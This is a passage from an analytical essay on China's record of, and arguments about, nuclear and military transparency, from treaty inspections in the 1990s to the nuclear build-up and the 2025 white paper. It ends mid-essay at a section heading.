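During the negotiations on the 1996 nuclear test ban, China had conducted fewer tests than the United States and was less able to detect them. It accepted that the treaty needed both a worldwide network of sensors and on-site inspections. Gallagher attributed most of its disagreements with the United States over the details to the gap in intelligence capabilities. The United States had its own satellites and other means of watching for tests, while China, like most countries, would depend on the international system.

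China therefore argued that the international network should include imaging satellites. The United States considered this an unnecessary expense because it already had its own satellites, and China lost the argument. China also wanted stricter rules for starting an on-site inspection, because it feared that powerful countries would use inspections to spy. Under the final text, an inspection needs at least 30 votes on a 51-member executive council. This makes an inspection much harder to start than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it.

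The dispute over satellites complicates the claim that transparency favors the strong. A country with poor intelligence may gain more from shared monitoring than a country that can already see most of what it wants. China wanted the international body to observe more from a distance and have less freedom to send inspectors.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty sets equal duties on paper, but they have not been tried in practice. The treaty has not taken effect because China, the United States and several other countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. No inspector has visited the Chinese test site under its rules. China has, however, contributed monitoring stations. Five of its radionuclide and seismic stations, which detect radioactive particles and ground tremors, have been certified since December 2016, and a station in Kunming that detects very low-frequency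 sound was certified in August 2025. In return, the treaty would limit other countries' testing and give China data that it might not be able to collect alone.

In his chapter of Li and Zhao's volume, Wu Riqiang writes that China and the United States switched positions after negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention and the test ban treaty. During the talks, the United States emphasized on-site inspections, while China was cautious and wanted more constraints on them. Afterward, the US Senate attached its own constraints when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Washington took a negative view of inspections under that convention and of follow-up work on the test ban. The Chinese government and Chinese companies welcomed inspectors.

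Wu used the reversal to argue that foreigners are wrong to think China cannot accept transparency. "Welcomed" may overstate China's attitude, since China later complained about the burden on its industry, and the test ban had involved no real inspections. But the reversal suggests that a government's bargaining position is a poor guide to how it will behave under a finished treaty. During negotiations, China could not know how intrusive the inspections would be or who would control them, but afterward it had rules that it had helped to write.

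### American visitors in the weapons laboratories

China's most surprising disclosures took place outside any treaty. Wu wrote that in the 1980s and 1990s Americans visited almost all the facilities where China researched and developed nuclear weapons, as well as its test sites, and talked with the weapons' designers. China knew that the visitors would learn a great deal and that some of them were professional intelligence officers.

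Wu attributed this openness to relatively high trust between the two countries, which he described as close to allies in the 1980s. Trust was probably not the only reason, because the contacts continued after relations worsened. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration began a program that brought American and Chinese laboratory scientists together for technical discussions and joint demonstration projects on arms control and nonproliferation. The same decade included the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 and several dangerous encounters between the two navies.

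The laboratory visits may also have benefited China, because foreign experts who had met competent designers and seen working laboratories would be less likely to dismiss the Chinese bomb, as Soviet officials had in 1969. This is an inference, since Wu did not give it as a motive, but he argued elsewhere in the chapter that some disclosures, such as news of missile flight tests, strengthen deterrence. He thought it harmful to disclose the number and location of China's weapons, or the precise range and accuracy of its missiles. As he described them, the visits revealed a lot about how China designed its weapons but not where they were.

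The exchanges ended after the Cox Report of 1999, in which a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American designs for thermonuclear warheads. Beijing called the accusation groundless. The United States later tried and failed to revive the exchanges, and Wu thought that even if they resumed, China would be less open than before.

The Cox Report may not be the only reason the visits ended. In the same month, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and China broke off military contacts in protest. The effects of the two events are hard to separate. The visits rested on goodwill, and no treaty obliged China to continue them. There was also no neutral body between the two sides, so what the visitors learned went straight to the government that was now accusing China.

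Between 2005 and 2011, China invited a series of American officials, including two secretaries of defense, to the headquarters of its missile force. It carefully limited this openness and kept the address of the headquarters an official secret.

### Arms sales and missile launches

The General Assembly set up the UN Register of Conventional Arms in 1991 and asked every government to report each year on its imports and exports of major conventional weapons, such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships. Reporting is voluntary, and there are no inspections. China took part at first but stopped in the late 1990s because the United States had begun to list its arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as a Chinese province, not a state that can import weapons. China resumed its reports in 2007, after the United States had dropped those entries.

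China suspended its reports because it objected to how another country filled in its form, not because it feared exposing a weakness. It resumed when that changed. By then its forces had grown much stronger, though the United States remained ahead. China revealed little by reporting, because every sale has a buyer and a seller, and the other government could disclose it anyway. China also gained little, mainly a better reputation and the same information from others. Since 2007 China has also reported its military spending to the United Nations every year.

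China's agreement with Russia on missile launches, signed in 2009, involves more sensitive information. Each country tells the other about launches of ballistic missiles and satellite rockets, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. Both have the same duty, even though Russia has many more nuclear weapons. In 2025, China's government still cited the agreement as one of its confidence-building measures.

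China and Russia had worked toward their agreement over many years. They settled their border dispute and agreed on ways to prevent dangerous military incidents. In 1994 they promised not to aim nuclear weapons at each other or use them first against each other. The United States agreed in 1998 only to stop routinely aiming its missiles at China. Gallagher found that American officials generally expected trust to grow out of practical cooperation, while Chinese officials wanted political commitments first, as happened with Russia.

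Launch notices also reveal little to a state with early-warning satellites, which will see a long-range missile take off anyway. The added risk is the advance warning, which Wu thought would make it easier for other countries to position equipment and collect technical data.

### Conditions that recur

The table compares the cases on four conditions that might explain why China agreed.

| Case | Equal duties | Multilateral body | Civilian or renounced activity | Return for China | Outcome |
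|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | No, lighter for nuclear-weapon states | Yes | Yes, civilian | Nuclear trade | In force |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Mostly, with one military research site | Japanese cleanup, chemical trade | In force |
| Test-ban inspections | Yes | Yes | Yes, China had stopped testing | Limits on others, monitoring data | Signed but not in force |
| Laboratory visits | No formal duties | No | No | Contact with US scientists, perhaps credibility | Ended after 1999 |
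| Arms register | Yes, but voluntary | Yes | No | Reputation, others' reports | Suspended, then resumed |
| Launch notices to Russia | Yes | No | No | Russian notices | In force |

Four of the six arrangements had a multilateral body. A weaker state has good reasons to prefer one, because it keeps the rival from acting as inspector and gives the weaker state a vote on the rules. The IAEA also has a duty not to share what it learns with other governments. The agreement with Russia shows that China can do without such a body when the duties are equal and political relations are good. The laboratory visits had neither equal duties nor a multilateral body, and they are the only arrangement that ended and never resumed.

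Equal duties are common in these cases, but China did not always require them. It accepted unequal duties in the safeguards agreement, where it had the lighter ones. None of these cases shows China accepting heavier duties than the United States.

Of the four conditions, the benefit China got in return is the weakest explanation, because governments rarely sign anything without expecting some benefit, and an observer can nearly always find one afterward. The best evidence that it mattered is the case of the Japanese weapons, where the convention gave China a specific legal claim against Japan and China began to use it within weeks.

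A simpler explanation for the whole record is that China may have agreed whenever disclosure left its ability to retaliate intact, and treated everything else as negotiable. None of the six arrangements required China to reveal how many nuclear weapons it had or where it kept them. Its refusal to join the American and Russian agreements on long-range nuclear forces fits this explanation, but it also fits the four conditions, because those agreements had no multilateral body and covered weapons that China had no intention of giving up.

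Six cases aren't enough to choose between these explanations. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in sixteen ways, and some conditions tend to occur together, since multilateral treaties usually impose equal duties. The cases also come mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, when China wanted foreign trade and acceptance by international organizations more than it does now. And China agreed to something in all six, so a condition that appears in most of them may be just as common among the proposals it rejected. The record does show that China could accept permanent duties and regular inspections while it was the weaker party, but not which of the conditions it would have been willing to give up.

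## 1991 to 2016: the claim that transparency favors the strong

While China was joining inspection treaties, its diplomats were also writing general principles about military openness, which applied to weapons of every kind. They made the claim that transparency favors the strong more cautiously than the scholars did, and seldom spoke openly of strong and weak states.

### The official principles

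Wu Riqiang traced China's official position on transparency in a 2016 chapter for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. The earliest text he found is a working paper that China gave to the UN Disarmament Commission in 1991. In the paper, China argued that openness is supposed to make the world safer, so it should not make any single state less secure. China also argued that states should agree on specific measures as equals and take part voluntarily.

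In March 1993, the Chinese delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, expanded this into eight points in *Position of the Chinese Delegation on Transparency in Armaments*. A month later, Peng Qingyuan, the legislator who said the best-armed countries must disclose first, presented nearly the same list at the parliamentary conference in New Delhi.

The delegation based its position on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter. It said that every country may keep forces that match its legitimate defensive needs, and that no transparency measure may weaken them. Countries also have a duty not to arm beyond those needs, though the delegation did not say who would decide what a country needs. It wanted the countries with the largest and most advanced arsenals to make drastic cuts and take the lead in publishing what they have and where they deploy it. Other countries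 could choose the measures that suited them.

Under the eighth point, measures to limit or reveal military uses of technology must not hamper peaceful uses, particularly in developing countries. AI chips have both kinds of use, so China could cite this point against a compute declaration that burdened its companies, although the text is about weapons and applying it to AI is an inference.

Chinese delegates returned to the subject in Geneva in 2008 and 2009 with four principles. They added that transparency is only one way of building confidence and doesn't necessarily bring security. In October 2009 Major General Qian Lihua, who ran the foreign affairs office of China's defense ministry, told an interviewer that openness about strategic intentions matters most. He said openness also depends on mutual trust, and that the United States had damaged that trust by selling weapons to Taiwan and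 sending surveillance ships and aircraft to China's coastal waters. He added that China already took the issue seriously and was showing foreigners more. China's 2010 report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty applied the principle of undiminished security for all to nuclear transparency, and the 2015 report kept much the same wording.

The table shows which ideas appear in each text. Except for the 1993 row, it is based on Wu's summaries and quotations, which may leave things out.

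| Text | No state loses security | Voluntary measures | Best-armed states go first | Intentions before capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 working paper | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1993 eight points | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2008–09 Geneva statements | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Qian's 2009 interview | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2010 treaty report, on transparency | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The two ideas that protect China from exposure recur most often. The demand that stronger states be the first to disclose appears only in 1993. If that demand had been China's main concern, its diplomats would probably have repeated it more often, as they did with the demand that the largest nuclear powers disarm first.

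Other countries have also endorsed the principle of undiminished security. As China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has pointed out, it is among the disarmament steps that the treaty's members adopted in 2000. Any state can use the principle to block a proposal in a negotiation, because each state decides for itself what would make it less secure.

All four ideas appear in *China to increase military transparency* (Luo 2007), a newspaper article by Luo Yuan, a researcher at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science. Luo was defending China's return to the UN arms register. He wrote that rich countries use openness to "brandish military power and deter others", while poor ones protect themselves "by being ambiguous rather than specific". He wanted all parties to disclose at the same time and also wanted the big military powers to take the lead, but he didn't explain how both could happen.

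### Unequal standards and missing trust

Wu found that most Chinese scholars stayed close to the official line but wrote more bluntly about power. Teng Jianqun argued in 2009 that it was impossible to judge the strong and the weak by one standard of openness. In May 2010 the United States announced that it had 5,113 nuclear warheads, 84% fewer than at its peak in 1967, and some commentators saw this as pressure on China to publish its own number.

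In *Transparency Conceals Fear*, Teng (2010) replied that countries with few nuclear weapons normally keep their policies ambiguous so that the weapons stay effective. He expected little from nuclear talks between such unequal powers. In the Chinese original, he compared such talks to an adult and a child discussing strategic cooperation. He also asked why Washington singled out China when Britain and France were secretive too. That comparison was weak, because France had announced a ceiling for its arsenal two years earlier.

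Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng, whose 2014 article Wu summarized, accused the United States of creating a "dilemma of transparency" for its rivals. They argued that Washington demands openness, the rival grows suspicious and refuses, and Washington uses the refusal to discredit and contain it. In their view, the United States gains most when the rival refuses. The arms register provides a little evidence against this. American entries about Taiwan had driven China out of the register, and the United States stopped making them, although continuing might have kept China out.

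Another scholar, Guo Rui, studied how mainstream Western media covered China's defense transparency. Guo found that the credit an outlet gave China for its progress depended on how friendly relations were between China and the outlet's home country, and did not rise as China made more progress. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that openness would earn them little praise, although a foreign defense ministry may notice disclosures that newspapers ignore.

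Chen Zhou, who edited a 2013 book on military transparency for the Chinese army's publishing house, concluded that trust has to come before transparency. While China is growing quickly and trust is missing, he wrote, Western countries would find pretexts to accuse it however much it disclosed. Wu connected this view with a Chinese preference for settling the large strategic question before the details. Western governments tend to start with small practical steps and hope trust will follow. Wu thought that small steps may never build trust and can harden a dispute, but that the Chinese approach produces nothing if the large question stays unresolved.

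Asking for trust first is also somewhat circular, because a state that shows its rival nothing until it trusts the rival gives the rival few reasons to trust it. Qian's version avoids this by naming steps the United States could take, such as ending arms sales to Taiwan. But those steps would not affect whether a Chinese missile would survive an attack, so the argument is then about bargaining rather than exposure.

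### Which secrets protect the weapons

Wu thought it was more useful to ask how a particular disclosure would affect China's ability to deter an attack than to argue about transparency in general.

| Disclosure | Effect on deterrence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of weapons | Harmful | Helps a rival plan a disarming strike |
| Storage and deployment sites | Harmful | Helps a rival plan a disarming strike |
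| Precise range and accuracy of missiles | Harmful | Lets rivals fit their war plans to them |
| Trajectory and guidance system | Harmful | Lets rivals design countermeasures |
| Rough size of the arsenal (no more than 300) | Harmless, perhaps helpful | Too vague for planning a disarming strike |
| Names of missiles in development | Helpful | Signals an ability to retaliate |
| Flight tests of those missiles | Helpful | Signals an ability to retaliate |

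A ceiling is safer than an exact number because it doesn't tell an attacker when it has found every weapon.

China's disclosures did not follow this list. The government said most about its intentions, less about the history of its nuclear program, less again about its current forces, and almost nothing about its plans. Other information came out by accident. In 2010 local media in Shaoguan, a city in southern China, reported that municipal leaders had visited a newly arrived army unit numbered 96166. Foreign analysts already knew this was a missile brigade, so they learned from the report where it had moved. In 2014 the website of an environmental monitoring center in Shaanxi province mentioned a site inspection connected with the DF-41, a long-range missile that no official Chinese institution was known to have confirmed. The website soon went offline.

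China had thus revealed the location of a missile brigade, which Wu considered harmful, while withholding a ceiling he considered harmless to reveal. Deterrence can't explain that pattern. Wu blamed much of it on habit and bureaucracy. After 1949 China faced serious threats and classified everything related to the military, and many of the rules remained after the threats had passed. By law a top-secret document should stay secret for no more than 30 years and a confidential one for 10, but in practice most remain classified after that because no agency gains anything by releasing them.

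If Wu is right, American concessions would not remove all of China's secrecy, because some of it has nothing to do with the United States.

### Chinese arguments for more openness

Some Chinese writers accepted that openness carries risks for a weaker state and still thought China was too secretive. Yang Chengjun was one of them. Developing countries, in Wu's summary of his view, lack confidence in the face of Western intelligence and so treat ordinary military exchanges as if they were secrets. Yang recommended more visits, hotlines and joint exercises. He also thought openness could deter. Yang (2007), in *More transparency will benefit the PLA*, called it a "smiling warning" to countries that play power politics. (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.)

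Fan Jishe, who wrote another chapter of the Carnegie volume, proposed in 2010 that China publish a white paper on its nuclear policy. It would explain why China limits its forces, why others should believe its promises, and what might make it change course. The proposal was modest because it mostly concerned intentions, which China already liked to discuss. The last item would have been new and probably the most useful to foreigners.

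Li Bin, the Tsinghua professor, expected openness to grow for four reasons, which he gave in a 2003 essay:

- As China's weapons became harder to destroy, their safety would depend on hiding where they were, and hiding how many there were would matter less.
- Taking part in the world economy would make China more open in some commercial fields.
- The internet would make information easier to share.
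- Commercial satellites would make some kinds of concealment pointless.

Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, developed the first of these points in more detail in *A Discussion of China's Nuclear Transparency Options*. Zhang wrote that China depended on "quantitative ambiguity" when it had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, all in silos and slow to fuel. Mobile missiles and submarines would let China rely on "geographical ambiguity" and worry less about publishing a total. Zhang still wanted the United States and Russia to declare first, and thought China might join negotiated reductions once they had come down to perhaps 500 to 1,000 warheads. While they were cutting, China could promise not to build above a stated level.

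The same reasoning applies to conventional forces. Lu Yin, a researcher at China's National Defense University, had said that transparency is "in favor of the strong, as deterrence". Kardon (2010), in *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*, pointed out that by this logic China should become more open as it grows stronger. He saw signs of a shift, since China had shown 52 new weapons systems at its 2009 military parade and publicized a missile defense test a few months later. But he judged most of this to be display, because a parade doesn't show whether the weapons work in combat or whether the army can use them. Li was more impressed, and in 2015 he named transparency as one of the two areas where China's nuclear policy had changed most visibly.

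Wu's recommendations were the most specific. He wanted a white paper that would set a ceiling of 300 or 500 warheads, name all of China's nuclear weapons, and announce that China had stopped making nuclear material for weapons and had no tactical nuclear weapons. He also wanted it to clarify whether China's cruise missiles and bombers had a nuclear role. He thought China should report nearly all its long-range missile tests, mostly afterward, and stop leaks, because they confused people and won China no credit.

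Wu also thought the government owed an explanation to its own taxpayers before it owed one to foreigners. At the time, it often informed foreigners first. The Chinese destroyer Guangzhou, for example, opened to visitors in Russia in 2007 but to the Chinese public only in 2010.

None of these writers asked China to publish exact numbers or locations. They disagreed with the government mainly about disclosing less detailed information, such as ceilings, production and the role of particular weapons.

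### When silence gives a state away

A result in economics seems to undermine the Chinese argument. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that a seller may be unable to hide poor quality by keeping quiet. Suppose that goods range evenly in quality from 0 to 100 and that any seller can prove the quality of its goods at no cost. Buyers assume that goods without proof are of average quality, 50, so every seller above 50 offers proof. Buyers then assume that the remaining goods average 25, so sellers above 25 offer proof too. This continues until only the worst seller has no reason to offer proof.

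Economists call this process unraveling. If it applied to nuclear forces, every state except the weakest would disclose its strength, and staying silent would not protect any state.

Unraveling depends on several conditions, and cost is one of them. Let c be the loss a state suffers by disclosing, on the same scale of 0 to 100. Suppose that every state weaker than some level t stays silent. A rival then assumes that a silent state has a strength of t/2. A state exactly at t gains nothing either way when

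t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

If disclosure loses a state 10 points, states below 20 stay silent. If it loses them 30, states below 60 do. At 50 or more, no state discloses, so other governments learn nothing from silence. Chinese scholars are in effect claiming that this loss, c, is close to zero for the United States and large for China, because China could not prove how many weapons it has without helping an attacker find them. If other governments accept that, they can't infer from China's silence that it is weak.

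Unraveling also fails if a state can't prove what it says, or if its audience can explain its silence some other way, such as by habit. It also requires everyone to agree on what counts as good news. A buyer always prefers higher quality, but a large arsenal that deters one country may frighten another into building more weapons.

The record suggests that these failures are common. Only three of the nine nuclear-armed states have ever declared the size of their stockpiles, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Unraveling would have led about eight to do so. Some foreigners also took China's silence as a sign of strength. Wu cited a Georgetown University team's estimate of 3,000 Chinese nuclear weapons and a Russian analyst's estimate of 1,600 to 1,800. The Georgetown team had run scanned Chinese documents, including blogs and forum posts, through translation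 software. Secrecy might have made an attacker more cautious, but it also gave other nuclear powers a reason not to reduce their arsenals.

### Why strong states hide too

The political scientist Branislav Slantchev argued in a 2010 article, "Feigning Weakness", that strong states may also have reasons to hide their capabilities, which would make secrecy poor evidence of weakness. In a crisis, a state that reveals its strength might persuade its opponent to back down, but an opponent that fights anyway can prepare for that strength. A state that expects war may therefore prefer to look weak and keep the advantage of surprise. Slantchev used the example of China, which secretly moved large forces into Korea in October 1950. American commanders badly underestimated them.

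China's nuclear forces do not fit this theory well. They exist to prevent a war, and they can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about them. The theory fits conventional forces better, and it might fit AI if a government valued surprise over deterrence. In either case, an outsider can't tell from secrecy alone whether a state is weak or strong.

Strong states can also have weaknesses to hide from adversaries who could exploit them. Between the world wars Britain was a leading power, yet it resisted inspections of its armaments. According to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the British navy's leadership warned in 1932 that some stocks had fallen dangerously low and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. A British minister spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard". The United States feared that inspectors would show Japan how weak American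 defenses in the Philippines were.

Coe and Vaynman built a model of such cases. One state might secretly arm, and another wants to monitor it. They might make a deal in which the first state stays unarmed in exchange for better terms on whatever they are disputing. It will keep the deal only if cheating costs it at least as much as it could gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

On the left, S is the most that the deal can offer the first state above what it would get as punishment. The state loses S if its cheating is revealed, either because the secret effort succeeds (with probability λ) or because it fails and monitoring detects it (with probability τ). On the right, W is what the state could expect from a conflict once it had armed, V is what it gets if caught, and k is the cost of the effort. The factor δ discounts the future. A more tempting weapon raises W, so monitoring must be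 better (a higher τ).

This sets a minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, because inspectors who look for banned weapons learn other things that would help in an attack. Beyond some point, the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and use what it had learned. No deal is possible if the minimum is above the maximum. If inspections didn't reveal this extra information, the two states could always reach a deal, even with imperfect monitoring and however tempting it was to cheat.

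After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programs also handled Saddam's personal security, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996, but it obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons.

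Better-designed inspections can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anytime and anywhere, but later realized it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower ones. At one production plant, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the building was a banned type without revealing details of the permitted missiles made there. Coe and Vaynman also suggested using a third party that both sides trust and that reports only whether a state is complying. This resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency's duty not to pass on what it learns in China.

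The model supports the Chinese argument in that monitoring can expose a state to attack even when its rival asks for it in good faith. It weakens the argument in that the danger depends on what else inspectors would see and how the rival could use it, and being the weaker party only makes the danger more likely. By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, the trade-off is worst where the government controls the press and the armed forces run the sites. Much of China's nuclear weapons complex probably fits that description, and a commercial data center fits it less well, though both judgments are inferences.

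### Does a peaceful state have anything to hide?

Western critics often argue that if China's nuclear policy is as unthreatening as its leaders claim, China should be willing to disclose more. They take its refusal as a sign that it is hiding a large weapons program. Wu called this argument untenable, because China's limited stock of nuclear material ruled out a hidden arsenal of thousands of weapons. He added that openness can clear up misunderstandings but can't settle real conflicts of interest. Even if China became as open as the United States, the two countries would still have to deal with China's rise.

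The critics' argument is wrong as a general rule. Iraq had no banned weapons and still kept inspectors out of sensitive places, and interwar Britain was hiding the fact that its stores were empty. A peaceful government also has a good reason for secrecy if it has a small nuclear force that would survive only if an enemy couldn't find it. But refusal still has some value as evidence. Iraq planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended, and inspectors could not have seen that plan.

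The critics have a better case against the secrets that Wu himself considered harmless. A peaceful China could have announced a ceiling, or said that it had stopped making material for weapons, without making its missiles easier to destroy. China did neither, and Wu doesn't explain why in his reply.

His reply also worked only as long as China's stock of nuclear material stayed roughly the same. China held around 300 warheads for decades and now has about 600, according to The Strategist's *Want an explanation for China's nuclear build-up?*. That is far below the thousands that Wu dismissed, but more than the 450 that his earlier estimate of China's plutonium would have allowed. Either the stock was larger than he thought, or each warhead uses less plutonium, or China has made more. Teng had predicted in 2010 that China would not greatly enlarge its arsenal, because economic growth came first.

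The growth doesn't prove that China was hiding a plan in 2010 or 2016, since governments change their minds. But if China had published Wu's ceiling of 300, it would have had to withdraw the figure or openly exceed it, and either would have given other governments a clear warning.

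## 2018 to November 2026: secrecy during the nuclear build-up

If China hides its nuclear forces because they are weak, it should hide less as they grow. Li Bin made roughly this prediction in 2003, when he wrote that the number of Chinese weapons would become less sensitive once they were harder to destroy. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, so the prediction can now be tested.

### What outsiders have counted

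China had around 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025, according to estimates cited by Wu. The latest estimate is about 620, from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reported that the Stockholm institute SIPRI also gave a figure of 620 in June 2026. SIPRI bases its tables on the same researchers' work, so its figure is not an independent check.

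The Pentagon put China's nuclear stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024 and said production had slowed. It still expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 but no longer repeats its earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035. Kristensen and colleagues could reproduce the Pentagon's current figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos. They think China stores nearly all its warheads away from the missiles.

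American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal have been wrong in both directions. In 1984 US military intelligence projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, when the Pentagon counted only a little over 200. More recent forecasts were too low. The general in charge of US nuclear forces said in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous estimate, according to *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026).

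The most visible part of the build-up is the 320 silos for long-range missiles that China began building in March 2020 in three northern desert areas: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. The silos are about three kilometers apart, and independent researchers found them in commercial satellite images. The Chinese government has not denied that the silo fields exist, but Kristensen and colleagues wrote that it has "barely acknowledged" them.

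China still keeps secret what the silos contain, though their locations are now public. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 of them with missiles. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and saw no widespread loading, though it could have happened between images.

This secret has some military value. Suppose that 100 of the 320 silos hold missiles and that an attacker wants to use two warheads on each silo it targets. It would need 200 warheads if it knew which silos were loaded, but 640 if it didn't. It would still need 640 if China announced that exactly 100 were loaded without saying which. Publishing the total would therefore do China little military harm, unless its rivals thought the number was much higher.

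Some of the silos may not have worked. In early 2024 the press reported a US intelligence finding that corruption had left silos with lids that would not open properly. That spring, satellite images showed covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably for repairs. A full and honest declaration would have exposed the faulty lids, just as it would have exposed the untrained missile crews of the 1970s, although American intelligence found out about the lids anyway.

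### The end of the plutonium reports

China has also not reported its stock of separated civilian plutonium to the IAEA since 2017, Kristensen and colleagues wrote, citing the Pentagon. In 2017, China had fewer than 300 warheads and had not begun building the silo fields.

The missing reports matter more now because plutonium can go into reactor fuel or warheads, and China is building the means to make much more of it. It has two fast-breeder reactors, a type that can produce more plutonium than it uses, at Xiapu on the southeast coast. The first began running at low power in 2023. By some estimates the pair could produce 330 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 warheads at the 4 kilograms each that Wu once assumed. China says the reactors are purely civilian, and some experts consider breeders a very inefficient way to make weapons material.

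China's silence about its civilian plutonium looks more like an attempt to hide future growth in its nuclear force than an attempt to protect the existing one. A plutonium figure would help foreigners judge how many warheads China could add, but it would not help an attacker find missiles.

Newer estimates of China's plutonium also help explain how it passed 450 warheads, the most that Wu's earlier estimate of 1.8 tons would have allowed. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, put the military stock at about 2.9 tons in 2023, enough for roughly 725 warheads at 4 kilograms each. Kristensen and colleagues think China's existing material could support about 1,000 warheads. To build more than that, China would probably need to produce more material.

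### Fu Cong's defense of ambiguity

In October 2020 Fu Cong, the head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, gave the Russian newspaper Kommersant an unusually direct defense of China's nuclear secrecy. The ministry published the transcript as *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020). Fu divided nuclear transparency into openness about doctrine and openness about numbers. He called China the most open of the nuclear-weapon states on doctrine because it unconditionally promises not to use nuclear weapons first. On numbers, he said China needed "a certain degree of ambiguity" to keep its deterrent effective.

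Fu's reasons were that China's force was "extremely limited", while the United States had up to 6,000 warheads and refused to promise no first use. He added that the United States was building missile defenses and wanted to place medium-range missiles near China. He would not even say whether China had more warheads than Britain or France.

Only the first of these reasons has clearly weakened since 2020. China's force of 620 warheads is larger than Britain's and France's combined, but the United States still has many more and is planning much larger missile defenses. By Fu's reasoning, a larger arsenal alone would therefore not end the secrecy.

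The interview also shows the limits of openness about intentions. Fu said China saw no need to "enlarge too much" its nuclear forces and had chosen not to expand them, though it had the money and technology to do so. Work on the silo fields had begun seven months earlier. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, dates the decision on the size of the new force to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16. If that is right, Fu either misled his interviewer, did not know the plan, or thought that more than doubling the arsenal was not "too much". In each case, a foreign government that had relied on his description would have been badly surprised.

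### Talks and launch notices

China and the United States held arms-control talks in November 2023, the first in nearly five years. China suspended them in 2024 over further US arms sales to Taiwan, which it said had damaged the political atmosphere the talks needed. The sales did not affect whether China's missiles would survive an attack. But China has long refused to separate nuclear issues from the wider relationship, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* points out. China had also left the UN arms register over Taiwan in the 1990s.

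In September 2024 Chinese officials unexpectedly notified the United States, France and some other countries before launching a long-range missile from Hainan Island into the Pacific. They did not notify Japan or the Philippines, which are much closer.

China gave notice again when a submarine fired a missile into the Pacific on July 6, 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026) reported that the navy had informed "relevant countries" in advance, but did not name the countries or the type of missile. MarineLink's *China Alarms Other Pacific Powers With Missile Test* (2026) reported that Australia, New Zealand and, this time, Japan received warnings only shortly before the launch.

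These notices are a real change, because China's only standing agreement to give such notices is with Russia. They are voluntary, so China decides each time whom to tell and how early. China also loses little by giving them, since Wu counted news of flight tests among the disclosures that help China.

Secrecy has also left a dispute over an alleged nuclear test unresolved. In February 2026 a senior US official accused China of conducting a secret test on June 22, 2020. International monitoring stations had recorded two small seismic events near the Chinese test site that day, but the organization that runs them could not establish the cause, and Norwegian seismologists did not rule out a small earthquake. China called the charge "completely groundless". An inspection under the 1996 test ban treaty might help settle the matter, but the treaty has not taken effect.

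### The white paper of November 2025

China's State Council Information Office said in the 2025 white paper that nuclear transparency should build trust between states, take account of each country's security, and be voluntary. The office also listed what China already provides, including 12 white papers on defense and arms control since 1995, six reports on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the launch notices.

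The paper describes the build-up only in general terms. The government wrote that it was improving early warning, command and control, rapid response, and its missiles' ability to penetrate defenses and survive an attack. Readers could not learn from this list that China had built 320 silos, though those who already knew about the silos could connect them with "rapid response". The government also named two areas, Chongqing and Qinghai, where it had closed nuclear weapons facilities. It did not mention the sites that appear to be expanding in satellite images, such as Pingtong, where China is thought to make plutonium parts for warheads.

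The paper contains no warhead total, ceiling or end point for the expansion. Wu had considered a ceiling harmless, so fear of a disarming strike is a poor explanation for leaving one out.

The wording on transparency has changed in small ways:

- The 2025 passage on transparency omits the 1993 demand that the best-armed countries disclose first.
- The treaty reports of 2010 and 2015 applied "undiminished security for all" to transparency. The white paper uses the phrase only for disarmament, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs applied it to transparency again in April 2026.
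- The preference for openness about intentions, which a Chinese general had expressed in an interview in 2009, is now in a government white paper. The government tied it to "the current international security situation", which leaves room to change it.
- In the April 2026 report, the ministry said nuclear-weapon states should increase transparency gradually and voluntarily. This at least accepts that they should become more open, though it sets no dates.

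Some of these differences may be accidents of drafting, but the absence of the 1993 demand suits a stronger China. If stronger states had to disclose first, China would now have to disclose before Britain and France. A rule that lets every state choose for itself does not require this. It is an inference that this advantage influenced the drafters.

### Wu's case for changing the tradition

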